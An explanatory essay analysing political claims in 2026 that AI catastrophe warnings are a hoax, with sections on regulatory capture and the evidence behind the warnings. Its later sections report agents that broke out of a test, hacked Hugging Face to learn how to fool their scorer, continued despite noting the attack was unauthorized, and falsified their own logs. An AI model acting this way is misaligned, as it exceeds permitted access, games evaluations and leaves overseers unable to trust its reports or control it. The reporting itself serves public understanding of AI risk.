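# AI Risk as a "Hoax" and AI as a New Industrial Revolution: Two Political Arguments Against Regulating AI

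## What was said about AI in late 2026, and the terms of the dispute

Between September and November 2026, President Donald Trump gave two reasons for refusing to put new restraints on artificial intelligence. He said that warnings of an AI catastrophe are a hoax, and that AI will bring economic change bigger than the Industrial Revolution, which rules would stifle. He was responding to the heads of some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, who had just asked for slower development and more oversight of their own work.

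A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to pursue a goal over many steps. It can browse the web, write and run code, and act on the results without a person approving each step. A swarm is a large group of agents working together. Loss of control is when AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably stop them. This might include an agent that has copied itself onto thousands of machines its operator cannot reach, but not one that ignores an instruction until its operator switches it off.

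Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Most AI harms that people experience in daily life, such as fraud or a lost job, are much smaller in scale, though they can be severe for the people affected.

Precautionary regulation restricts or tests a technology before anyone has proved harm, because the harm might be grave or irreversible. Drug licensing, for example, requires a manufacturer to show a regulator trial results before selling a medicine. The alternative is to let companies build and sell what they like, then prosecute or sue whoever causes damage. Trump rejected precaution for AI but kept the power to punish damage afterward, and he publicized that power.

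### The call for a slower pace

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). On 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's main rivals.

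Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, he wrote that since roughly the summer AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and Amodei thought that without checks it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems. Second, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face. He granted that it had hurt no one and cost little, but argued that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow as models improved. He put no probability on this. The botnet would be a huge economic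 disaster but would not necessarily meet the definition of a catastrophe given above, whereas the worse damage he feared later would.

The essay is easy to misread as a demand for a halt. Amodei ruled that out in so many words. By pacing he meant that companies should take enough time to align their models, that is, to make the models' behaviour match what their developers intend, and to put safeguards around them, while outside evaluators check that the work has happened. He set out three steps:

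1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can inspect how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Bank supervision offers a precedent, since regulators sometimes place staff inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
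3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei also explained why he had not asked for this earlier. He thought the pause campaigners suggested in 2023 made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to show the faults that mattered and researchers would have had nothing to study. By 2026 they had plenty to study, and he thought even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

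Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei over the same weekend. Altman accepted that a slower pace had disadvantages but thought it was justified. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He wanted Washington to help with international coordination. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably too, but Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, called the fears overblown.

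A different objection came from people who want regulation but distrust the companies warning about AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race with no rules would produce the worst outcomes. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all. His objection is about who holds the power, and it does not support the claim that the danger is invented.

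### Trump's replies

Trump responded on Monday 14 September with a series of social media posts. He wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX". He claimed that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He said the one guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. He also mocked the executives' business sense, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. ABC News reported that stocks slipped that morning on the prospect that companies would build AI infrastructure more slowly.

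Trump had already ruled out an uprising of the machines on 3 September, before the essay appeared, according to an item linked from *Трамп назвал развитие ИИ в США масштабнее промышленной революции* (2026), by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The posts of 14 September added the claim of a conspiracy. Later that day Trump telephoned Huang, who was recording a podcast, and the two agreed that alarm about AI was excessive, a much milder charge than that of a hoax.

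Trump's posts were also less hands-off than the word "hoax" suggests. Roytburg notes that Trump claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei. Trump also said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things, and it had acted against the company before. Even at his most dismissive, he was arguing that the government's existing powers were enough with him as president, not that it should leave AI firms alone.

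Pressure for new rules kept growing the following week. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped found modern AI, told US senators that Congress had about a year to act. Leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China signed.

On 22 September Trump addressed the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The speech lasted 37 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), and covered Iran, Ukraine, drugs and Venezuela, among other subjects. Near the start, Trump boasted of working to remove every "unnecessary regulation" on American business, according to the transcript published by the Washington news outlet Roll Call. He raised AI about half an hour in.

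Trump began by saying that his government rejected every effort to build what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He was rejecting international supervision, which The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) also took to be the main point. He then said that US government documents would use "super intelligence" from then on, because the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He called the technology amazing, not fake, and added, "but we have to be careful".

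Despite that concession, Trump said the people urging care were the same people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years, and who were "now saying that AI is going to kill us all". The parallel depends on climate change being a hoax, which Kovac (2026) calls false in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. Trump also told the delegates that whoever wins in this technology wins, that America was well ahead of China, and that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".

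The fuller transcription in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026) includes what being careful would involve. Trump named the Department of Justice, which he said his administration had already used "very powerfully" in this area, and other law enforcement bodies that could rein things in if they had to. Prosecutors generally act once someone has broken a law. Their work can deter and punish, but it is the opposite of precautionary regulation and offers little against irreversible harm. The exact wording of Trump's remarks is somewhat uncertain, since Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, found no official White House transcript that day and observed that news outlets' versions differed in places. The reports agree on the refusal, the new name and the comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

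The next day's programme at the UN showed how far apart the president and the companies were. Altman, Amodei and the head of Hugging Face were due to brief the Security Council at a session France had organised on malicious use of AI and loss of control. The two sides still met on 29 September, when Trump took reporters' questions after a luncheon on AI. Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026), lists Amodei, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among the speakers. One of the first questions was who should be held responsible when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking.

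In November, Trump's reported remarks put less emphasis on the claim that AI risk is a hoax but still promoted AI as a source of economic growth. He flew to Manila on 17 November, two weeks after his party's defeat in the midterm elections, and arrived near the end of a summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to The Business Times' *Trump meets regional allies in Manila ahead of China visit* (2026). There he offered to work with the ASEAN countries on what he now called superintelligence, which could create jobs and advance science and medicine, according to the summary in The Star's *Trump offers to work with Asean on superintelligence* (2026). He also said AI could be the basis for the fastest leap in economic development since the Industrial Revolution, according to the Russian report in RIA Novosti's *Трамп назвал искусственный интеллект главной возможностью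 роста экономики* (2026).

Three days later, at a White House press conference, he went further. According to the Russian version carried by RIA Novosti, he told reporters that people were saying, believe it or not, that AI was bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and that he agreed. This differs from his earlier claim, because the fastest leap *since* the Industrial Revolution could still be smaller than the Industrial Revolution itself.

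### Two arguments, separately held

The two arguments rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the other. They are easy to mistake for a single argument because Trump made both within a few sentences at the UN.

The hoax claim is that warnings of AI catastrophe are deliberate deceptions. It is as much about the people who give the warnings as about the machines. Someone who thinks Amodei is sincere but wrong, or prone to exaggerate, does not believe the hoax claim. Huang's public position, that the fears are overblown, is therefore a weaker claim.

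The growth-first argument is that AI's economic gains are so large that governments should not slow its development as a precaution. It depends on the gains being large, on precautionary rules preventing a good part of them, and on that loss outweighing whatever safety the rules would provide. All of this could be true without anyone lying about AI's risks.

If the hoax claim were true and AI posed no danger, the growth-first argument would be almost unnecessary. Even a modest benefit would be reason enough to leave AI unregulated, without any comparison to the Industrial Revolution. The size of the benefit matters only when there is some danger to weigh it against. A person can accept that the danger is real and still put growth first, because they think the risk is small, that governments can deal with it later, or that it is worth taking. Parts of the UN speech are closer to this position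 than to the posts of 14 September. The speech says that new technologies bring challenges and require care, but that the United States will encourage AI anyway.

A person can also accept the hoax claim and reject the promise of growth. Someone who thinks AI is an overrated product might regard both the talk of extinction and the talk of a new industrial age as ways to sell it.

Amodei holds neither of Trump's positions, though he shares the premise that AI could bring large benefits. In the essay where he asked for a slower pace, he also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he objected to treating AI as a throw of the dice with fixed odds of disaster. He argued that the odds depend on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. If that is right,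 rules could reduce the danger while keeping most of the benefit, and his disagreement with the growth-first argument is about how much a slower pace would reduce growth. In the September essay, he expected that progress would "still seem fast".

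## What calling AI risk a hoax asserts

The hoax claim, that warnings of AI catastrophe are deliberate deceptions, has three premises in its full form:

1. The warnings are false.
2. The people who give them know that they are false.
3. Those people coordinate for gain, which could be money, market share or votes.

Strictly, a hoax requires only a falsehood and one person who knows it is false. Trump's version also includes coordination, since he wrote of a conspiracy and promised that "brilliantly run Destructive Forces" would not stop AI during his term. The promise appears in a post that the conservative blogger sundance (2026) quotes at length in *Vice President JD Vance Comments on AI Frontier Companies Requesting Govt Regulation*.

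The hoax claim is less likely than any one of its premises because all of them must be true. Suppose someone is 70% sure that the warnings are false, sees a 30% chance that the people behind a false warning would know it was false, and sees a 50% chance that such liars would be working together. Multiplying the three gives a probability of about 10% that the warnings are a hoax. The figures are only an illustration, but they show that someone can doubt that AI will kill everyone and still think a hoax is unlikely.

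People often confuse the claim that AI risk is a hoax with four weaker claims. The first is that the warnings are mistaken, and the people giving them honestly believe something untrue. The second is that they are exaggerated, because the danger exists but is smaller than the warnings suggest. The third is that they are premature, because AI could become that dangerous but is still too weak to justify new rules. The fourth is that they are self-serving, because the people giving them stand to profit. A self-serving warning can still be true, just as a roof may leak even though the roofer who says so would be paid to fix it.

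### How much each speaker claims

Trump makes the strongest claim. He listed the AI warnings alongside the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and he accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, adds that Trump had also used the word "hoax" for the Epstein files and for complaints about the cost of living. The list shows whom Trump blames, but it is not evidence that Amodei or Hinton privately disbelieves what he says in public.

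David Sacks is harder to place because he has made nearly every claim on the scale at different times. He is a venture capitalist who co-hosts the technology podcast *All-In*. He spent a year as the White House's "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's science council, according to Basu (2026), *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*.

In August 2025 Sacks argued that the predictions of doom had failed (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). Pessimists, he said, had expected a single model to start improving itself and leave every rival behind. Instead, five big American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability. Open-source models, which anyone can download, offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He said people still had to prompt the models and check their output, and the models were "still at zero" at setting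 their own objectives.

Calling AI risk a hoax asserts that the warnings are mistaken. Comparing predictions with events is a respectable way to argue this, but the comparison covers only events up to the date it was made. A year later, Amodei called for a slower pace because AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors.

By October 2025 Sacks was accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The next month he argued that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured, in what Fortune (2025) summarised as a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

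In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". He and his co-hosts also suggested that the wider alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, which is the hoax claim or very close to it. Basu reports that they tied the alarm to the election season and to growing competition from open-source AI.

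Yet in the same month Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were overblown and that "this is becoming a panic". People in a panic are sincerely afraid, so the two remarks are consistent only if a few organisers are lying and everyone else believes them. In that case, the evidence for a hoax has to be about the organisers.

Jensen Huang has made only weaker claims. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he called the end of humanity "complete nonsense" and "science fiction", which implies that the warnings are mistaken. He added that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", which implies that the warnings are self-serving. He named no company and did not say that anyone was lying. Vice President JD Vance was milder still, telling reporters that AI obviously carried risks but that companies begging for regulation felt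 "like a bit of a Trojan horse". According to Prokerala's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), he did not explain what he thought the companies would gain.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to an essay that Marc Andreessen published in June 2023 on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. Andreessen borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was sinful, and bootleggers supported it because they sold alcohol illegally. He likewise divided the people who warn about AI into true believers and those who stand to gain. He said some safety researchers "are paid to be doomers" and compared the movement to an apocalyptic cult.

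Accusing people who warn about AI risk of being a cult doesn't go as far as calling the risk a hoax, and partly contradicts it, since members of a cult believe what they preach. Andreessen's main argument was that it is a category error to expect a computer program to want anything, let alone to want to kill people.

One can also reject the warnings without accusing anyone. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that AI was an incremental step in the long spread of mathematics and data through modern life, and that people still did the central work behind its most celebrated results. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, scoffs at the warnings but wants more regulation. He thinks talk of doomsday distracts the press from a deadlier problem, which is that America's public-interest regulators no longer function.

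### Regulatory capture at its strongest

Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve the firms they govern. Suppose a safety law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on outside evaluators, tighter security and lawyers. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but all of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. The law would force the start-up out of the market even though it applies equally to both companies.

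Rules can also burden open-source developers most, because they cannot monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it. A law that requires either would in effect ban their product, which is the cheap one that undercuts the market leaders. The leaders also employ most of the experts, so officials will rely on them to draft the standards. In any other industry, an agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly would look like a cartel. Andreessen predicted "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023).

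This suspicion had some basis at the time. Sam Altman had recommended requiring a licence for AI systems above a certain level of capability, while saying that he too opposed regulatory capture (Fortune, 2023). Licensing is the classic way to keep competitors out, though a high threshold would exempt small firms until their systems approached the frontier.

Capture does not require anyone to lie. Andreessen wrote that the bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are sincere and right. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. By his account, the largest banks shaped it to suit themselves and then grew larger. This makes capture a serious objection to particular rules, such as a licence that only three companies could afford. But it is weak support for the hoax claim, because the argument applies equally if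 the danger is real and everyone involved believes in it.

### Whether the people who warn believe it

The idea is much older than the companies. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) traces the idea that machines might supplant people to at least 1863, in the work of the English writer Samuel Butler. The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version within computer science in 1965, when he wrote that intelligent machines might design ever better machines. He called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The modern version came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Scientists such as Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did, according to Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*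 (2018). None of these writers and scientists had an AI product to sell. Yudkowsky did work for a non-profit funded by donations to study the danger, so Andreessen's remark about paid doomers applies to him to some extent, but very little to Hawking.

Geoffrey Hinton's career is hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings are an act. He worked at Google for a decade and left in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He is famous for helping to create the technology, work that won him a Nobel Prize in 2024, and he would have kept that fame if he had said nothing. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton, spent his career at a university in Montreal and gives similar warnings.

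The company leaders have an obvious financial interest, but they began warning about AI before most of that interest existed. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and soon afterwards he asked governments to regulate it. OpenAI launched that December and released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly eight years after the blog post, so it is unlikely that Altman invented the danger to protect ChatGPT. Amodei, then at Google, co-wrote a paper on preventing accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, although the paper dealt with harms much less severe than extinction.

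This record shows that the story wasn't made up to protect existing sales, but it doesn't rule out other motives. Altman was months away from starting a laboratory when he wrote the post, and fear of what others might build helped OpenAI attract staff and donors.

Andreessen told readers to watch what AI's builders do and ignore what they say. They keep building the technology they say might kill everyone. Sacks made a similar point in September 2026 when he asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

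One answer to Sacks is that someone who sincerely feared a race would have reason to ask the government to step in. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and leaves the danger about the same, and rivals who agree to slow down together may break competition law. But someone who wanted a cartel would also ask the government to step in, so an observer cannot tell the motive from the request alone.

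A better test is what the rules would cost the companies. Trump raised it himself when he asked, as grounds for suspicion, which industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. If the rules would ruin Anthropic and OpenAI, Amodei and Altman are arguing against their own interest, which is good evidence that they mean it. If the rules would enrich the two companies, regulatory capture explains the request. The hoax claim therefore depends on the rules being profitable, which contradicts the premise of Trump's question.

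Trump did qualify his claim by writing that regulation would bankrupt the companies "if strongly implemented", and executives might well ask for strict rules expecting to get soft ones. Companies have made such calculations before. In 2009 Philip Morris supported a law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes, and its competitors called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. The company's selfish reason for backing the law doesn't change the fact that cigarettes cause cancer.

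Amodei's proposals look costlier than that. The outside evaluators would burden the leading companies but not small firms below the frontier. A slower pace would delay Anthropic's products at a time when the company was preparing to go public.

Anthropic was also unlikely to capture this government. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models, as ABC News reported. Asking this government for closer supervision was an unlikely way to win favours, though it would make more sense if Anthropic was thinking of Congress or a later president.

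### Money and coordination

Sacks is right that the movement has money and organisation. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict AI rules or moratoriums. She traces much of their funding to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and count AI among the gravest risks. Fortune names two donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who has since gone to prison for fraud.

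Some of the money reached Washington. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gives away much of Moskovitz's fortune, set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of Horizon fellows. Fellows focused on AI policy went on to work in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two congressional committees very important to AI rules. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, Sacks has also pointed out that AI staff from the Biden administration took jobs at Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

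Sacks could make more of one financial link. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried both funded warnings about AI and invested in Anthropic, which might profit from regulation.

All this evidence supports the premise that people coordinate, and some of it supports the premise that they gain, but none of it bears on whether they are lying. Donors who feared an AI catastrophe would fund research groups and place young experts in government, just as donors who fear cancer pay for laboratories and lobbyists. Sacks's own side also funds efforts to influence policy. According to Basu, he has given his blessing to a midterm election operation with more than $100 million to spend on Trump's AI agenda and on punishing candidates who want tougher rules.

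A single plot is also hard to reconcile with the conflicts among the supposed plotters. Musk has sued OpenAI, and Amodei thinks the campaigners who wanted a pause in 2023 were wrong. There is also evidence against a scheme on the Democrats' behalf. A person familiar with the meeting told ABC News that Altman met Trump privately at the Republican midterm convention in Dallas the week before the "hoax" posts.

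### Why motives do not settle the question

Andreessen conceded in his essay that it is not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and then addressed the arguments themselves. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis instead states that the people who warn of extinction are wrong and that the only question is why they do it. His explanations include the long memory of nuclear war, lost faith in democratic government, and an internet that rewards frightening stories. But these can explain why people hold a mistaken belief only after someone has shown that it is mistaken. Philosophers call judging a belief by its origins the genetic fallacy.

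Motives do matter to how much weight a warning deserves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Someone who puts the danger at 5% starts with odds of 1 to 19. If Amodei would be just as likely to warn of the danger whether or not it were real, his warning leaves the estimate at 5%. If he would be twice as likely to warn of it when it is real, the odds become 2 to 19, or just under 10%. Proof that he is biased returns the estimate to the original 5%, but lowering it to zero would require evidence that AI is safe.

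The same rule applies to people who say AI is safe. Huang's company sells chips to Anthropic and OpenAI, and his good relations with the Trump administration coincided with permission to resume some chip exports to China, according to Axios. Andreessen and Sacks are technology investors. All three would have reason to call AI safe even if it were not, so their word should persuade a listener about as little as Amodei's.

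### "The very same people"

Trump's remark at the United Nations about a 12-year warning on global warming seems to offer a track record for the people who warn about AI. The New Indian Express quoted him as saying that "the very same people" had given both warnings.

The 12-year figure dates to October 2018, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, published a special report on warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. The panel found that the world would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at the current rate. To limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, countries would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero by about 2050. Journalists subtracted 2018 from 2030 and wrote that the world had 12 years to act.

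The panel gave the figure as a deadline for cutting emissions and did not predict that everyone would die when it passed. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, came closer to Trump's version in January 2019, when she spoke of the world ending in 12 years unless people dealt with climate change. She later said she had not meant it literally. When Trump spoke, 2030 was still more than three years away, so even the prediction as he described it had not yet failed.

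The people warning about AI are also not the same people who warned about the climate. Amodei, Altman, Hinton and Coxon did not write the climate report, and none of them is known for predicting that warming would kill everyone. Politicians and voters do overlap, since many of the European governments that asked for binding AI rules also favour strict climate targets. But the two worries do not always go together. Baum found that the policy writer Oren Cass had cited the prospect of superintelligence as a reason to worry *less* about the climate.

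Lewis has a better version of the argument, which does not depend on who made the predictions. He lists predicted catastrophes that never happened, including the age of famine that the *New Republic* announced in 1964 and the collapse that others expected when the world's population reached four billion. Most predictions of doom fail, so a new one should start with a low probability. This reasoning is sound up to a point, and it is a good reason to ask for strong evidence.

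This argument doesn't fully succeed, partly because nobody would survive to add a correct prediction of human extinction to such a list. Lewis also includes a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Covid-19 arrived within months and killed seven million over three years, by the count Lewis uses. He counts the prediction as a failure, but a government that had acted on the warning would have been glad of it.

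The climate comparison shows one weakness in the AI warnings. Climate projections rest on fairly simple physics, much of which students can demonstrate in a laboratory, whereas AI projections rest on ideas about intelligence, which is far harder to define. Baum therefore expected scholars to be less likely to reach a consensus on superintelligence than on the climate. A sceptic can fairly say that the case for AI catastrophe is less settled than the case for global warming, but Trump cannot make this argument because he calls both of them hoaxes.

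### A forecast from 2018

In the same paper, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked whether doubt about superintelligence would become a political tool. He defined politicised scepticism as doubt that people voice in public for some purpose other than improving understanding of the subject. His model was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s told officials and the public that the link between smoking and cancer was unresolved and that regulation should therefore wait. Baum took no side on whether superintelligence was dangerous.

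In 2018 Baum found only hints of a campaign to politicise doubt about superintelligence. The sceptics were not running advertisements, and they mostly did not attack the scholars they disagreed with, though one of them, Oren Etzioni, had quoted a comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump and apologised for it. Only two of 45 projects aiming at human-level AI were dismissive of the risks. But Baum expected such a campaign to work well if it came. The uncertainty would be hard to resolve because nobody can safely run the decisive test. Many computer scientists also sincerely doubted superintelligence already, so a campaign would find credible voices without paying them.

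Much of this has happened. A campaign now has more than $100 million, and the attacks are personal and unapologetic. The alliance of investors with a president hostile to regulation resembles the mix of industry and ideology that Baum found behind earlier campaigns. According to Basu, people inside the AI labs fear that warning about catastrophe will soon mark someone as an opponent of Trump.

Baum was less accurate about who would cast doubt on the risk. He worried most about the corporations that would build superintelligence, but by 2026 the heads of two of the leading ones were warning about it, while investors, a chip supplier and the White House dismissed the risk. He did note that a company might voice concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise that they care about nature. That explanation fits companies that warn of danger and resist regulation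 better than it fits companies that ask for regulation.

Tobacco companies argued for delay by saying that the science was uncertain. Trump instead says that the answer is known and that the other side is lying.

Baum's definition depends on intention, so it is as hard to prove that the sceptics meet it as it is to prove that the people who warn about AI are running a hoax. Investors gain from Trump's position, but that does not show that Trump or Sacks privately believes in the danger, just as Anthropic's planned share sale does not show that Amodei privately disbelieves in it.

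## The evidence behind the warnings

The hoax claim requires the warnings about AI to be false, but there are several warnings, and some could be true while others are false. People have warned that AI agents can escape their developers' control, that more capable agents could do enormous damage, and that AI could kill everyone.

The evidence also varies in strength. Events that have already happened are the strongest, because they are known to be possible. Tests are weaker, because researchers choose the conditions, which may differ from those outside the test. Forecasts are the weakest, but there is little other evidence about the risk of human extinction.

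### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on their hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI wanted to learn how dangerous its models could be, so it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Most of the activity came from an internal-only research model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and no person directed the attack.

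OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. The company intended the agents to work separately and offline. Some of those that were stuck found a way to use a shared internal service as a message board, where they left notes for one another, and also found a way onto the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI.

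Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read that the scoring program would also check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the exam had no such check, so breaking into another company's servers did not raise their scores.

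Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and continued, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated.

OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, during training. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. They repaired the service, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face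 as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. By the end of that day, agents had gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reported that observers saw the incident as the first loss of control outside a laboratory, and warned that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

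It is debatable whether this was loss of control in the strict sense. The agents acted against OpenAI's wishes for well over a week, but OpenAI began shutting down the test runs once its alarm went off. It had lost track of the agents more than it had lost the power to stop them. Nobody has yet seen an operator unable to stop a swarm that it knew about and wanted to stop.

The investigation had weaknesses too. OpenAI invited the investigators, gave them six days on its premises and could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

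These weaknesses don't make it plausible that someone invented the incident. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone had linked it to OpenAI, so staging it would have required either Hugging Face's help or a real crime. Admitting its part has also exposed OpenAI to official scrutiny. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the incident.

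### The UN panel's brief

On 21 September, the day before Trump told the United Nations that he rejected global control of AI, a scientific panel set up by the UN published a brief on the incident. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who come from all regions, but they serve as individuals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

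In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio described three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. Bengio said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

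The panel offered two explanations of what went wrong. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, and that safeguards in general are not keeping up with what AI can do. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security would largely solve the first problem but only delay harm from the second, because a more capable agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them.

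The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives neither a probability nor a date for severe loss of control, according to the brief's web page. The panel wrote that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that "no reliable estimate" exists. But it did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring, and argued that OpenAI's success in stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to stop more capable ones.

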